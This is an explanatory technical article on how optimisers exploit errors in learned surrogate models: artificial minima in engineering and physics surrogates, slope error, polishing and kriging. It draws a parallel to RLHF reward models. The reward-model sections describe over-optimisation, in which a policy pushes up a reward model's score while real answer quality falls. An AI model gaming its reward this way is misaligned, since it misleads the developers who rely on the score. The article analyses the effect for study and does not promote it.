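# How optimisers exploit the errors of a learned surrogate model: artificial minima and over-optimisation

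## Surrogates, optimisers and reward models

A surrogate model is a learned function that stands in for a quantity too slow or expensive to compute directly. Engineers use surrogates to search for good designs, and AI developers use one kind, the reward model, to train chatbots towards answers that people like. Both groups fit a model to a limited set of measured examples, then run an optimiser, an algorithm that searches for the input with the best value, on the model instead of the real quantity. The optimiser returns the input with the best predicted value. How good that input really is depends on the model's error there, which tends to be larger than the model's average accuracy would suggest.

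### Replacing a slow simulation

An airfoil is the cross-section of a wing. An engineer who wants an airfoil with less drag needs to know the drag of each candidate shape. The standard tool is computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which is slow because it solves the equations of airflow numerically on a fine grid around the shape. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization*, needed the drag of each candidate at six flight speeds. CFD took 12 minutes per candidate, and a neural network took 0.09 seconds. Their search tried 1,664 candidates, which would have required 9,984 simulations and 41.6 hours with CFD alone. The network takes one CFD result at cruising speed as an input, so the search with the network still required 1,696 simulations and took 7.7 hours. Building the database behind the network took another 830 hours,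 but the same network can be used for many design problems.

A surrogate can also be easier to optimise than the program it replaces. XFoil, a widely used airfoil program that needs much less computation than CFD, takes only about 73 milliseconds per run. But it sometimes returns no answer, and its predicted drag has sharp corners as the shape changes, which make gradient-based optimisers stop too early. *NeuralFoil* (Sharpe and Hansman, 2025) trains a neural network to reproduce XFoil's results with a smooth function. The network's most accurate version matches XFoil's drag to within 2.0% on average on a hard test set, and runs 100,000 analyses in 12 seconds, compared with 42 minutes for XFoil.

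To fit a surrogate, the engineer first describes a shape by a list of numbers $x$ (18 of them in NeuralFoil). Write $f(x)$ for the true objective, the function one actually wants to minimise, which here is the simulated drag. "True" is relative, since a simulation only approximates real air, but the simulation is what the surrogate has to match. The engineer samples shapes $x_1, \dots, x_N$, simulates each one, and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a flexible function $\hat f_\theta$, often a neural network, to minimise the average squared error:

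$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat f_\theta(x_i)-f(x_i)\right)^2$$

Yang and colleagues fitted their basic network this way, using 17,386 CFD results from 1,420 airfoils and holding back 18% of them as a test set. Sharpe and Hansman generated 7.9 million cases and used a variant called the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones, so a few very bad cases do not dominate the fit.

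What remains after training is the prediction error $e(x)$, the surrogate's value minus the true value. In other words:

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) + e(x)$$

A negative $e$ means that the surrogate underestimates the drag, so the shape looks better than it is. After training, $e$ is a fixed function of $x$, so querying the same shape again gives the same error, and averaging repeated queries doesn't reduce it as it would reduce random noise in a laboratory measurement. Training also keeps $e$ small only on average over the kind of shapes that the engineer sampled, so the error can be large for one shape even when the average is very small. Engineers quote drag in counts, where one count is 0.0001 in drag coefficient. A surrogate that is exact on 999 test shapes and 30 counts too low on one more has a mean absolute error of only 0.03 counts.

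### Moving downhill

The next task is to find the $x$ that minimises $\hat f(x)$. Most methods for smooth functions use the gradient, written $\nabla \hat f(x)$, which is the list of slopes of $\hat f$ with respect to each design variable. The gradient points in the direction in which the function rises fastest, so the simplest method, gradient descent, takes a small step the opposite way and repeats:

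$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\nabla \hat f(x_t)$$

$\eta$ sets the step size. For $\hat f(x) = x^2$, the slope at $x$ is $2x$. Starting from $x = 3$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the first step gives $3 - 0.1 \times 6 = 2.4$ and the second gives 1.92. The steps get smaller as the slope decreases.

Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes (for $x^2$ it is 2 everywhere). The higher the curvature of a valley, the faster it rises as one moves away from the bottom. With several variables, the curvature can differ from one direction to another, and a table of second derivatives, the Hessian matrix, describes it.

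Gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero. If the curvature there is positive in every direction, the point is a local minimum, lower than all the points around it. The global minimum is the lowest point in the whole search space. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, which doesn't show whether a local minimum is also the global one, so it usually ends at the bottom of whichever valley it started in. In an example with just two design variables from Gramacy's textbook chapter *Chapter 7 Optimization*, 100 searches with different random starting data ended in what look like three or four different local minima.

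Surrogates suit this kind of search because their gradients take almost no computation. Estimating a gradient from the simulation itself takes roughly two extra runs per design variable at every step, or about 36 runs per step for an 18-parameter airfoil. A neural network is a chain of simple differentiable operations, so software can compute its exact gradient by the chain rule. In *CANTO* (2026), for instance, a neural surrogate trained on 400 CFD simulations predicts the drag and lift of simplified car bodies. A standard gradient-based optimiser starts from the lowest-drag acceptable design in the dataset and follows the surrogate's exact gradients. Only the finished designs are then simulated with CFD, on grids of about 22 million cells.

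Other engineers check the surrogate during the search. In the loop that *Chapter 7 Optimization* describes, the engineer evaluates the true objective at each point the search proposes, adds the result to the training data, refits the surrogate and searches again. Each round requires one resource-intensive evaluation, but it corrects the surrogate where the search has been. If the surrogate stays fixed, its errors remain uncorrected until the search ends.

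### Reward models

Chatbot developers face the same problem, but they want answers that people would judge to be good, which no simulation can compute. Having people score answers is slow and expensive, and training requires scores for a very large number of them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned model to score answers in place of people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one of several stages in training current language models, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. RLHF covers qualities that are hard to specify or check, such as style.

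People find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give each a consistent mark, so the training data are comparisons. Each item holds a prompt, two answers and a record of which one a person chose. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number $r(y)$, the score of answer $y$. (The prompt is an input too, but the notation is simpler without it.) The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

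$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))\right)}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to give a high probability to the choices people made, by minimising the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$ over the dataset. This loss is again an average over sampled examples, though it differs from squared error. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero.

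Unlike drag, reward is better when higher, so we treat maximising it as minimising its negative. The true objective $f(y)$ is then the negative of the true reward, the surrogate is $-r(y)$, and $e(y)$ is the difference between them as before. A negative $e(y)$ means that the reward model overrates the answer.

The model that produces the answers is the policy, described by the probability $\pi(y)$ it gives to each possible answer. The simplest way to optimise against the reward model is best-of-n, which draws $n$ answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, and $n$ controls how strongly the method optimises. Reinforcement learning repeatedly samples answers, scores them and adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. It uses gradients with respect to those parameters rather than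 the answer itself, because text comes in discrete words and can't be changed in small continuous steps as the shape of a wing can.

### How far a policy has moved

Both methods shift probability towards high-scoring answers, and researchers measure the shift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and an optimised policy $\pi$ it is:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

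The logarithms are natural ones. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as $\pi$ concentrates on answers that were rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use a toy policy with only two possible answers, each with probability 1/2, one of which scores higher. Best-of-2 returns the worse answer only if both draws produce it, which happens a quarter of the time. The probabilities therefore move from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/4 and 3/4, and the divergence is:

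$$\tfrac14\log\frac{1/4}{1/2}+\tfrac34\log\frac{3/4}{1/2} = -0.173+0.304 = 0.131$$

For best-of-n in general, researchers commonly quote the value

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which comes to 0.193 for $n = 2$, more than the 0.131 just computed. Several earlier papers had treated this expression as exact, and Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. In the toy case the two come apart completely. The real divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.693, since the policy can do no more than return the better answer every time, while the formula keeps rising with $n$. With long answers the formula is much safer, because it is close to exact whenever $n$ draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice. If no single answer has a probability above one in a billion, the error at $n = 1000$ is below 0.002. The formula gives 3.6 for $n = 100$ and 5.9 for $n = 1000$, so ten times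 as much sampling adds only about 2.3.

In reinforcement learning nothing as simple as $n$ fixes the distance, and developers usually add a penalty to hold it down. Written as a minimisation, the objective becomes:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[-r(y)\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the surrogate's average score over the policy's answers. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which leaves less room to raise that score. Lambert notes that much RLHF research concerns how best to use a divergence budget, a limit on how far the policy may move.

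### The same structure twice

| | Airfoil design | Chatbot training |
|---|---|---|
| True objective | Simulated drag | Minus the quality that people would see in the answer |
| Surrogate | Neural network that predicts drag | Reward model, with the sign of its score flipped |
| Search space | Shapes, as lists of about 20 numbers | All possible answers to a prompt |
| Optimiser | Gradient-based or evolutionary search | Best-of-n or reinforcement learning |
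| Training data | Sampled shapes with their simulated drag | Pairs of answers with a person's choice |

Surrogates are usually tested on examples held back from training. On such examples, the network of Yang and colleagues was very accurate, with an average error of about 1 count on the drag measure they wanted to reduce. They then ran an evolutionary search, which mutates and recombines a population of shapes and needs no gradients. They ran it five times from each of three starting airfoils and used CFD to simulate the shapes with the lowest predicted drag. The average errors on those shapes were 9.9, 4.5 and 27.5 counts for the three airfoils. In the third case, the network predicted a drag reduction of 92.9 counts, but the simulated reduction was 65.4.

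The starting airfoils may account for some of these errors. The first lay outside the training data, and the third had unusually high initial drag, which Yang and colleagues suggest may explain its larger errors. But the errors also grew during the search, which a bad starting point alone would not explain.

The gap can be small. *ShapeBench* (2026) reports a drag problem with several operating conditions in which four optimisers searched for designs using NeuralFoil. NeuralFoil's figures for the resulting designs were all within 0.50% of XFoil's, and the designs ranked the same way under both. NeuralFoil had hundreds of times as much training data as the network above, yet optimisers still exploited surrogate errors in the benchmark's single-condition problem.

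With reward models, the effect can go so far that answers get worse as their scores rise, which researchers call over-optimisation. Decision analysts have long known a related statistical effect, the optimiser's curse, in which the option with the best estimate turns out on average to be worse than its estimate. A surrogate can do well on random test examples and still fail in these ways, which raises the question of why a search finds errors that the random examples miss.

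## Artificial minima: how a prediction error becomes a place to stop

A gradient-based search follows the slope of the surrogate, which can be badly wrong even where the predicted value is almost right. The search stops where the slope of the error cancels the slope of the true objective, because the surrogate is flat there, even though the true objective still falls in some direction. Berguin (2024), in *Jacobian-Enhanced Neural Networks*, saw this on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem, where ripples no larger than the network's prediction error trapped the optimiser in "artificial local minima".

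### The slope condition

The surrogate is the true objective plus the error, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. Away from the edges of the search region, a gradient-based search comes to rest where that sum is zero:

$$\nabla f(x) = -\nabla e(x)$$

With several design variables, "slope" means the length of the gradient. The equation requires the true gradient and the error's gradient to be equal in length and opposite in direction. If the error's slope is at most $G$ throughout the region, the surrogate can be level only where the true slope is $G$ or less, so the search can't stop anywhere steeper.

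Some of these stops are harmless because they are real minima that the error has shifted slightly. Adding the error gradually, so that the surrogate is $f + te$ and $t$ rises from 0 to 1, separates them exactly from artificial minima. Each real minimum drifts as $t$ rises. An artificial minimum is a local minimum of the finished surrogate that did not start out as a minimum of $f$. It appears partway, when the slope of the added error first becomes steep enough to cancel the slope of $f$.

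On steeper ground the search makes real progress. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, use a standard inequality to show this:

$$\nabla f \cdot \nabla \hat f \;=\; \|\nabla f\|^2 + \nabla f \cdot \nabla e \;\ge\; \|\nabla f\|\left(\|\nabla f\| - \|\nabla e\|\right)$$

If the true slope is larger than the error's slope, the right-hand side is positive, so the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. A short enough step down the surrogate's gradient then also lowers the true objective, even if it isn't in the best direction.

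### Small errors with steep slopes

An error can be small everywhere and still have a steep slope. Take one design variable and the error $e(x) = a\sin(kx)$. Its size never exceeds $a$, but its slope is $ak\cos(kx)$, which reaches $ak$. With $a = 0.01$:

| $k$ | Largest error | Steepest slope of the error | Slope of the surrogate where the true slope is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
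| 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 2 | −1 to 3 |

All three surrogates would score about the same on a test set, since their average squared error is roughly $a^2/2$. On a true slope of 1, a search on either of the first two surrogates descends without stopping. With $k = 200$, a search that takes small steps gets stuck within one ripple, a distance of about 0.03, behind a barrier only 0.007 high. Steps much longer than a ripple can jump over the barrier, so the outcome also depends on the optimiser. On a gentler true slope of 0.1, the surrogate with $k = 20$ would trap the search too.

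Making the surrogate more accurate doesn't necessarily help. Yao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator*, give the example of a true objective $x^2$ on the interval from −1 to 1, with the surrogate

$$\hat f_k(x) = x^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sin(k\pi x)$$

As $k$ grows, the largest error shrinks towards zero, but the steepest slope of the error stays at $\pi$. The true slope never exceeds 2 on this interval, so the error's slope can cancel it anywhere. At $k = 100$ the surrogate is accurate to within 0.01 but has about 100 local minima. A small-step search that starts at the right-hand end stops at about $x = 0.993$, where the true value is 0.986, compared with a true minimum of 0.

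Engineers usually train and test a surrogate on values alone, so neither the loss nor the test score measures the mismatch between its slopes and the true ones. This mismatch can create false minima even when the true problem is well behaved, as *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026) points out.

Chemists and physicists ran into this problem with density functional theory, which computes a system's energy from the density of its particles. The ground state has the density with the lowest energy, so researchers can look for it by training a model to predict energy from density and then minimising the model's prediction. Costa, Scriva and colleagues (2022) report in *Deep learning density functionals for gradient descent optimization* that standard networks easily learn accurate energies for ground-state densities, but that their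 gradients are often too jagged for a stable search. *Understanding Machine-learned Density Functionals* (2014) offers an explanation. The training densities vary in only a few directions, so the model has no information about the slope in the others, and the errors in those many directions add up to a large error in the gradient.

Costa and colleagues overcame this obstacle by adding a layer that averages across the network's internal channels, which made the searches stable. More recently, searches on the learned functional in *Stable and Accurate Orbital-Free DFT Powered by Machine Learning* (2025) reached gradients as small as $10^{-13}$ (in atomic units of energy) for smaller molecules. A near-zero gradient shows that a search has settled, but it may have settled in an artificial minimum, so the paper sets a separate accuracy threshold for the density.

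Bian and Xie provide the best-controlled evidence on value error and slope error. They used a small neural network to propose steps to a conventional optimiser, which kept a step only if the true objective fell by enough. They ran it on 117 problem instances built from 13 standard test functions. In one version, the training loss included estimates of the true gradient as well as values, and the optimiser kept 70% of the proposed steps. When they trained on values alone, it kept 15%. The first version solved 84 instances to high accuracy and the second solved 66, about the same as the 67 that the optimiser solved with no network. Thirteen functions is a small sample, but the two versions differed only in the gradient term of the loss.

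Bian and Xie also measured slope error directly, by training networks on points sampled from balls of different sizes. In a ball of radius 0.01, the largest slope error was typically 5.5% of the true slope. In a ball of radius 3.2, with the same number of samples, it was 157%, so the guarantee of real progress no longer held. As the ball shrank, the error levelled off at around 5%, so a search could still stall once the true slope became small enough.

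### Other reasons for a search to stop

A search that ends at a disappointing point may have found a real local minimum of the true objective rather than an artificial one. To check, the engineer can evaluate the true objective at points close to where the search stopped, which takes about two simulations per design variable. If the true objective clearly falls in some direction, the engineer can follow it down. The descent will end nearby after a small gain if the surrogate's error has only shifted a real minimum, but will keep going if the minimum is artificial.

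An easier test is to train a second surrogate from a different random start. Its errors will be somewhat different, so real minima should reappear in about the same places and many artificial ones should not. The result is only suggestive, because two networks trained on the same data can share errors.

Measurement noise can also produce false low points. Querying the same point twice is enough to detect noise because the value changes, whereas a trained surrogate's error at that point stays the same. The two are easy to confuse because researchers often call a jagged but fixed surrogate "noisy".

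Random noise distorts slope estimates even more than values. In an inventory simulation that Bian and Xie studied, costs were around 222 and varied by about 3.5 between runs at the same design. Each slope was estimated by dividing the difference between two such costs by a step of 0.14. This gave an error of about 35 per variable, while the true slopes were around 1.

Finally, the optimiser may have stopped too early. If the surrogate's gradient at the final point is clearly not zero, a restart with a larger budget or a stricter stopping rule should let the search continue. If the gradient is zero, as it is at an artificial minimum, an optimiser restarted from that point will stay there.

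Noise can also cause early stops. When Bian and Xie added 1% random noise to their test functions, runs ended after using 22% of their evaluation budget, compared with 62% without noise. The optimiser compared two noisy values to decide whether to accept each step, and it rejected more and more steps until the run stalled. The number of proposals from the network fell from 18,682 to 152 across the experiment, while the share the optimiser accepted fell only from 84% to 52%. So most of the lost progress came from the optimiser's own test, and a better surrogate would have helped little.

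### What a limit on the error guarantees

There is a reassuring result for an optimiser that finds the surrogate's global minimum. Suppose that the error is at most $E$ in size at every point of the search region. Let $\hat x$ be the global minimiser of the surrogate and $x^*$ that of the true objective. Then:

$$f(\hat x) \;\le\; \hat f(\hat x) + E \;\le\; \hat f(x^*) + E \;\le\; f(x^*) + 2E$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no point has a lower surrogate value than $\hat x$. The regret, or how much worse the chosen point is than the best one on the true objective, is therefore at most $2E$. It can reach $2E$ only if the surrogate underestimates the chosen point by $E$ and overestimates the best point by $E$.

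In Yao and colleagues' example with $k = 100$, the limit on regret is 0.02. The surrogate's global minimiser, at about $x = -0.005$, has a regret of 0.000025. But the local search that stopped at $x = 0.993$ had a regret of 0.986, nearly fifty times the limit. The proof doesn't apply to that point because the middle step fails for a point that is only lower than its neighbours.

A local search has a weaker guarantee. If it starts at $x_0$ and only moves to points with lower surrogate values, then by the same argument, with $x_0$ in place of $x^*$, its final point is at most $2E$ worse than $x_0$. So within the region where the limit holds, artificial minima can't make the design much worse than it was, and they mostly do harm by stopping the search before it finds further improvements.

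A limit on slope error does protect a local search, at least for an objective with a single bowl-shaped valley. If the curvature of $f$ is at least $\lambda$ in every direction, *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* proves that any interior point $x$ where the surrogate is level satisfies:

$$f(x) - f(x^*) \;\le\; \frac{\|\nabla e(x)\|^2}{2\lambda}$$

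For the parabola $x^2$, $\lambda$ is 2. At $x = 0.993$ the slope error is 1.986, so the formula gives 0.986, which equals the regret of the trapped search. Even without assuming a single valley, Yao and colleagues bound how steep the true objective can be at a false stop. Their bound depends on both value error and slope error, because their surrogate predicts a physical field and a separate formula computes the objective from it.

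The main weakness of the $2E$ guarantee in practice is that $E$ is the worst error anywhere the search can go, which an average test error doesn't measure. In the earlier example, the average error was 0.03 counts, but $E$ was at least 30. If the search leaves the region that the training data cover, there may be no useful $E$. *A newcomer's guide to deep learning for inverse design in nano-photonics* (2023), which covers the design of tiny optical structures, warns that such searches run a high risk of converging to "non-physical minima" of the network. It mentions alternating between the surrogate and exact simulations during the search as one safeguard.

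### Minimising a kriging surface

Engineers encountered artificial minima long before neural surrogates became common. Their usual surrogate was kriging, which machine learning researchers call Gaussian process regression. For a simulation without random noise, it fits a smooth surface, the mean prediction, through every measured point and estimates how uncertain that surface is between points. The natural way to use it is the loop described earlier, in which each search minimises the refitted surface.

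This often works well. In Gramacy's example in *Optimization*, the loop did much better with a limit of 50 evaluations than a standard gradient-based optimiser applied directly to the true function. But each new search started from the best point found so far, and Gramacy calls the method "still a local affair".

The search can even fail to find a local minimum. Jones (2001), in *A Taxonomy of Global Optimization Methods Based on Response Surfaces*, gives an example in which the surface is lowest at a point the engineer has already measured. The surface passes through the data, so its value there is exact, but its slope is wrong because the true function is still falling. Measuring the point again adds no information, so the loop has converged to what Jones calls "not even a local optimum".

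Jones concedes that the two points would rarely coincide exactly. But an engineer needs a stopping rule, and one such as "stop when the surface's minimum is very close to a measured point" could fail in the same way. Jones proposes measuring the true function slightly to either side of the point where the search stopped. This forces the surface's slope to match the true slope, and in the example the search then moves on and finds the local minimum.

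Matching slopes has limits too. In another example, the next step overshoots and brings no improvement, so an engineer who stopped at the first failure would stop too early. Adding a trust region, a zone around the current point that shrinks whenever a step fails, guarantees convergence to a point where the true slope is zero, though that point may be a saddle or a flat spot. A method can guarantee finding the global minimum of a general continuous function only if it keeps returning to unexplored areas until its samples come arbitrarily close to every point.

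Jones sorts the available methods into seven types and shows where each runs into trouble:

| How the method chooses the next point | Problem that Jones demonstrates or notes |
|---|---|
| Minimise a fitted quadratic | Can settle far from any minimum, and more data may not help |
| Minimise a surface that passes through the data | Can stop at a local or artificial minimum |
| Minimise the prediction minus several standard errors | Can rule out the area that holds the global minimum |
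| Maximise the probability of beating a target | Very sensitive to the choice of target |
| Maximise the expected improvement | Slow if the first samples are misleading |
| Find where a known goal value is most credible | Requires a goal in advance |
| Do the same for several possible goals | Heavy computation |

The three methods in the middle of the table use kriging's uncertainty estimate to push the search into unexplored areas. That estimate comes from the same data as the surface, so it can be wrong in the same places. Jones's extreme case is a sine wave that the engineer happens to sample only at its crests. The fitted surface is flat and the estimated uncertainty is zero everywhere, so the expected improvement is also zero everywhere, including at the troughs.

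## Why flat regions hold more artificial minima

An artificial minimum can form only where the slope of the surrogate's error is steep enough to cancel the slope of the true objective. That slope is small throughout a flat region, so an error too gradual to create minima in a steeper region can create many there, some of them far from the true minimum.

### One error on four bowls

Take the one-variable objective $f(x) = \frac{m}{2}x^2$, a bowl with its minimum at 0 and the same curvature $m$ everywhere. Its slope is $mx$. Let the surrogate's error be $e(x) = 0.01\sin(20x)$, whose slope is $0.2\cos(20x)$. The surrogate is level where the two slopes cancel:

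$$mx = -0.2\cos(20x)$$

The right-hand side always lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so every level point satisfies $|x| \le 0.2/m$. The search can therefore stop only within 0.02 of the true minimum when $m = 10$, but up to 2 away when $m = 0.1$.

A level point is a minimum where the surrogate's curvature, $m - 4\sin(20x)$, is positive. At $m = 10$ the curvature is at least 6 everywhere, so the surrogate has a single minimum. At $m = 0.1$ the curvature changes sign twice in every ripple. The ripples are $2\pi/20 = 0.314$ apart and minima can occur only in a zone 4 wide, so there is room for about $4/0.314 = 12.7$ minima. Solving the equation numerically gives 13.

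| Curvature $m$ | Zone that can hold minima | Number of minima | Position of the farthest | True value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 1 | −0.019 | 0.0017 |
| 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | −2 to 2 | 13 | −1.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | −20 to 20 | 128 | 19.95 | 1.99 |

The true minimum has a value of 0, so the last column is also the regret of a search that stops at the farthest minimum. At $m = 0.1$ the regret is 18 times the largest error. A search that starts at $x = -3$ and takes small steps ends at this farthest minimum. The barrier in front of it is only 0.0003 high, and a step of more than about 0.03 would clear it. But the barriers get higher towards the centre, and the last one before the lowest minimum is about 0.015 high.

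The pattern in the table follows from the slope condition. The farthest minimum is roughly $0.2/m$ from the centre, where the true value is

$$\frac{m}{2}\left(\frac{0.2}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{0.02}{m}$$

Making the bowl ten times shallower therefore puts the farthest minimum about ten times as far away and makes the regret there about ten times as large, even though the surrogate's error is exactly the same. An optimiser that finds the surrogate's global minimum avoids this problem. At $m = 0.1$ that minimum is at $x = -0.077$, where the regret is 0.0003, and the $2E$ limit means the regret there can never exceed 0.02.

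Ripples in the surrogate do not always create artificial minima. Parts of the surrogate curve downwards once $m$ falls below 4, but a second minimum appears only when $m$ is below about 1.35. Between these values, the ripples change how steep the surrogate is without reversing its slope.

### The Rosenbrock valley

In problems with several variables, a flat region is often a valley that is steep across and shallow along its length. The Rosenbrock function is a standard example:

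$$f(x_1, x_2) = (1-x_1)^2 + 100\,(x_2 - x_1^2)^2$$

Its valley follows the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$, and its minimum value is 0, at (1, 1). Berguin limited the search to the square where both variables lie between −2 and 2. The function reaches 3,609 at one corner of that square but falls only from 1 to 0 along the valley floor between (0, 0) and (1, 1). At the minimum, the curvature is about 1,000 across the valley and 0.4 along it.

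Berguin evaluated the function at 181 training points, 81 on a regular 9-by-9 grid and 100 from a Latin hypercube, a sampling scheme that covers the range of each variable evenly. One surrogate network learned from the values at those points, and an otherwise identical one learned from the slopes as well. Berguin checked that training had converged equally well for both, then ran a gradient-based search on each network and on the true function.

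The search did not reach the true minimum at (1, 1) with either network. The ordinary network's contours undulated slightly where the valley flattens out, and the search settled in one of these undulations. The gradient-trained network had weaker undulations, but its search got stuck too. The training data probably included the true minimum, because a 9-by-9 grid that runs from edge to edge of the square has a point at exactly (1, 1).

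Gradient training works by adding slope errors to the loss. In Berguin's version, one training point contributes

$$\frac12\left(\hat f - f\right)^2 + \frac12\sum_j \gamma_j\left(\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial x_j} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2$$

where the weights $\gamma_j$ are normally 1. The extra term makes ripples expensive. For an error of $a\sin(kx)$, the average squared slope error is $k^2$ times the average squared value error, which is a factor of 400 for the ripple in the bowl example.

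Bian and Xie describe another way the extra term suppresses ripples when the slopes in the training data are estimated from pairs of nearby values. If the surrogate passes through both values, its slope can differ from the estimate only if it curves between them, so penalising the difference in effect penalises curvature. They present this as an idealisation, since a trained network passes only approximately through its data. *Enhancing finite-difference based derivative-free optimization methods with machine learning* (2025) found that gradient training also helped surrogates built from Gaussian bumps (radial basis functions) instead of neural networks.

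Gradient training probably fell short in the Rosenbrock valley because slopes have the same problem of scale as values. The slope is about 5,000 at the steepest corner of the square, but never more than 2 on the valley floor between (0, 0) and (1, 1). A slope error of 2 makes almost no difference at the corner but can cancel the descent completely on the floor. Bian and Xie's measurements are consistent with this explanation. In their tests on balls of different sizes, gradient training cut the largest slope error by a factor of between 1.16 and 1.66, but it did not remove the error of about 5% that remained in the smallest balls. A second hidden layer did not remove it either, and made the error in the smallest balls about 7% larger when they trained on values alone.

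### Polishing

Berguin's remedy, called polishing, is to continue training the network with much larger weights on small slopes:

$$\gamma_j = 1 + 1000\,\exp\left(-\left(0.1\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right)$$

A slope of 0 gets a weight of 1,001, a slope of 10 gets 369, and a slope of 30 gets 1.1. The network becomes more accurate in flat regions but less accurate elsewhere, so Berguin applies polishing only to a network that already fits the whole function well. After polishing, the search reached the true minimum almost exactly.

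This result comes from only one function of two variables, with one search shown for each surrogate. The formula also increases the weight of every small slope in the training data, including those on hilltops and at saddle points, which don't help a search for a minimum. In a problem with many flat regions, the extra weight would be less well targeted than it was here.

Polishing also depends on accurate slopes. Some simulation programs can compute them directly by adjoint methods, but with older programs the engineer has to estimate them from differences between nearby values. Berguin tested how much slope error gradient training can withstand by making such estimates with larger and larger steps on the Rastrigin function, a bowl with regular ripples. Once the average error in the slopes exceeded about 7%, the network did worse than one trained on values alone. Changing $\gamma$ to another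 constant did not help, so a larger weight seems useful only when it varies from place to place.

The 7% limit may not apply to other functions, and in flat regions even a good estimate can fail to meet it. At the Rosenbrock minimum the true slope is 0, but estimating the slope in $x_1$ from the values at 1 and 1.01 gives 4.05, because the function curves sharply across the valley. Polishing would then give this wrong slope a weight of about 850. Estimates from points on both sides of the minimum would be much better, though they take more simulations.

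### Are the errors larger in flat regions?

Berguin attributes the artificial minima to how networks learn. Berguin's explanation is that training reduces the loss most by improving accuracy where the function changes a lot, because the loss penalises errors there heavily and errors near a flat minimum hardly at all.

Squared error doesn't literally work this way, because an error of 1 adds the same amount to the loss on the valley floor as at the corner where the function reaches 3,609. The network may be less accurate in flat regions for some indirect reason, or it may be just as accurate there, with errors that are large only compared with how little the function varies.

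A surrogate may plausibly be less accurate in flat regions for indirect reasons. Early in training, the largest errors tend to occur where the function takes extreme values. These errors dominate the loss, so a network of limited size will mostly adapt to them. Flat valleys can also contain little data. Only about 1.5% of the Rosenbrock square has values below 1, so about three of 181 evenly spread points would fall there.

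*Efficient Learning of Accurate Surrogates for Simulations of Complex Systems* (2022) compares two ways of choosing training data for this function. Surrogates trained on random samples reached a good overall test score sooner, but those trained on points an optimiser had visited were much more accurate in the narrow channel around the minimum. An engineer choosing between the two methods by test score would therefore have picked the one that was less accurate near the minimum. However, optimisers often stop soon after they reach a large plateau, so optimiser-directed sampling collects little data there.

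The other possibility fits Berguin's description better. The undulations that trapped the search were within the network's general level of prediction error, which suggests that the network was no less accurate in the valley than in the rest of the square. The bowl example also shows that unequal accuracy isn't necessary, since all four bowls had the same error everywhere and the shallowest still had 128 minima.

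*Multi-stage Neural Networks* (2023) helps to explain why training leaves such errors behind. In its example, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, leaving an error of around $10^{-4}$ across the whole training range. Most of this error consisted of high-frequency ripples, which have steep slopes for their size. A second network trained only on the leftover error reduced the total error to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. So networks could represent the function far more accurately, but ordinary training had stopped making progress once the error was small relative to the function as a whole.

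The traps in the Rosenbrock valley therefore probably came from errors of ordinary size, perhaps with some contribution from sparse data. Berguin doesn't report the errors in the valley separately, so we can't be sure. More samples in the valley will help if it lacks data. But if the errors are merely large relative to the function's variation there, the engineer has to give small variations more weight in training, as polishing does.

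A simpler way to do that is to train on the logarithm of the objective, an option in the surrogate-based search package *mlr3mbo* (2026). On a log scale, an error of a given size is a fixed percentage of the value. A 10% error is about 361 at the highest corner of the Rosenbrock square but only 0.1 where the function equals 1. This helps only if the flat region also has low values, as a valley floor does. On a high plateau, it would make the problem worse. Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so the package first rescales all values to between 0 and 1.

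### Random errors in many dimensions

With one variable, a bowl that is ten times shallower has about ten times as many minima. With many variables the number can grow exponentially. Physicists worked out the details while studying glasses, whose atoms can settle into an enormous number of different arrangements. Fyodorov and Nadal (2012), in *Critical Behaviour of the Number of Minima of a Random Landscape*, analysed a function with the same form as a surrogate for a simple bowl:

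$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{N} x_k^2 + e(x)$$

Here $N$ is the number of variables, $\mu$ is the curvature of the bowl, and $e$ is a smooth Gaussian random field, a random function whose values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The field's statistics are the same everywhere (stationary) and in every direction (isotropic).

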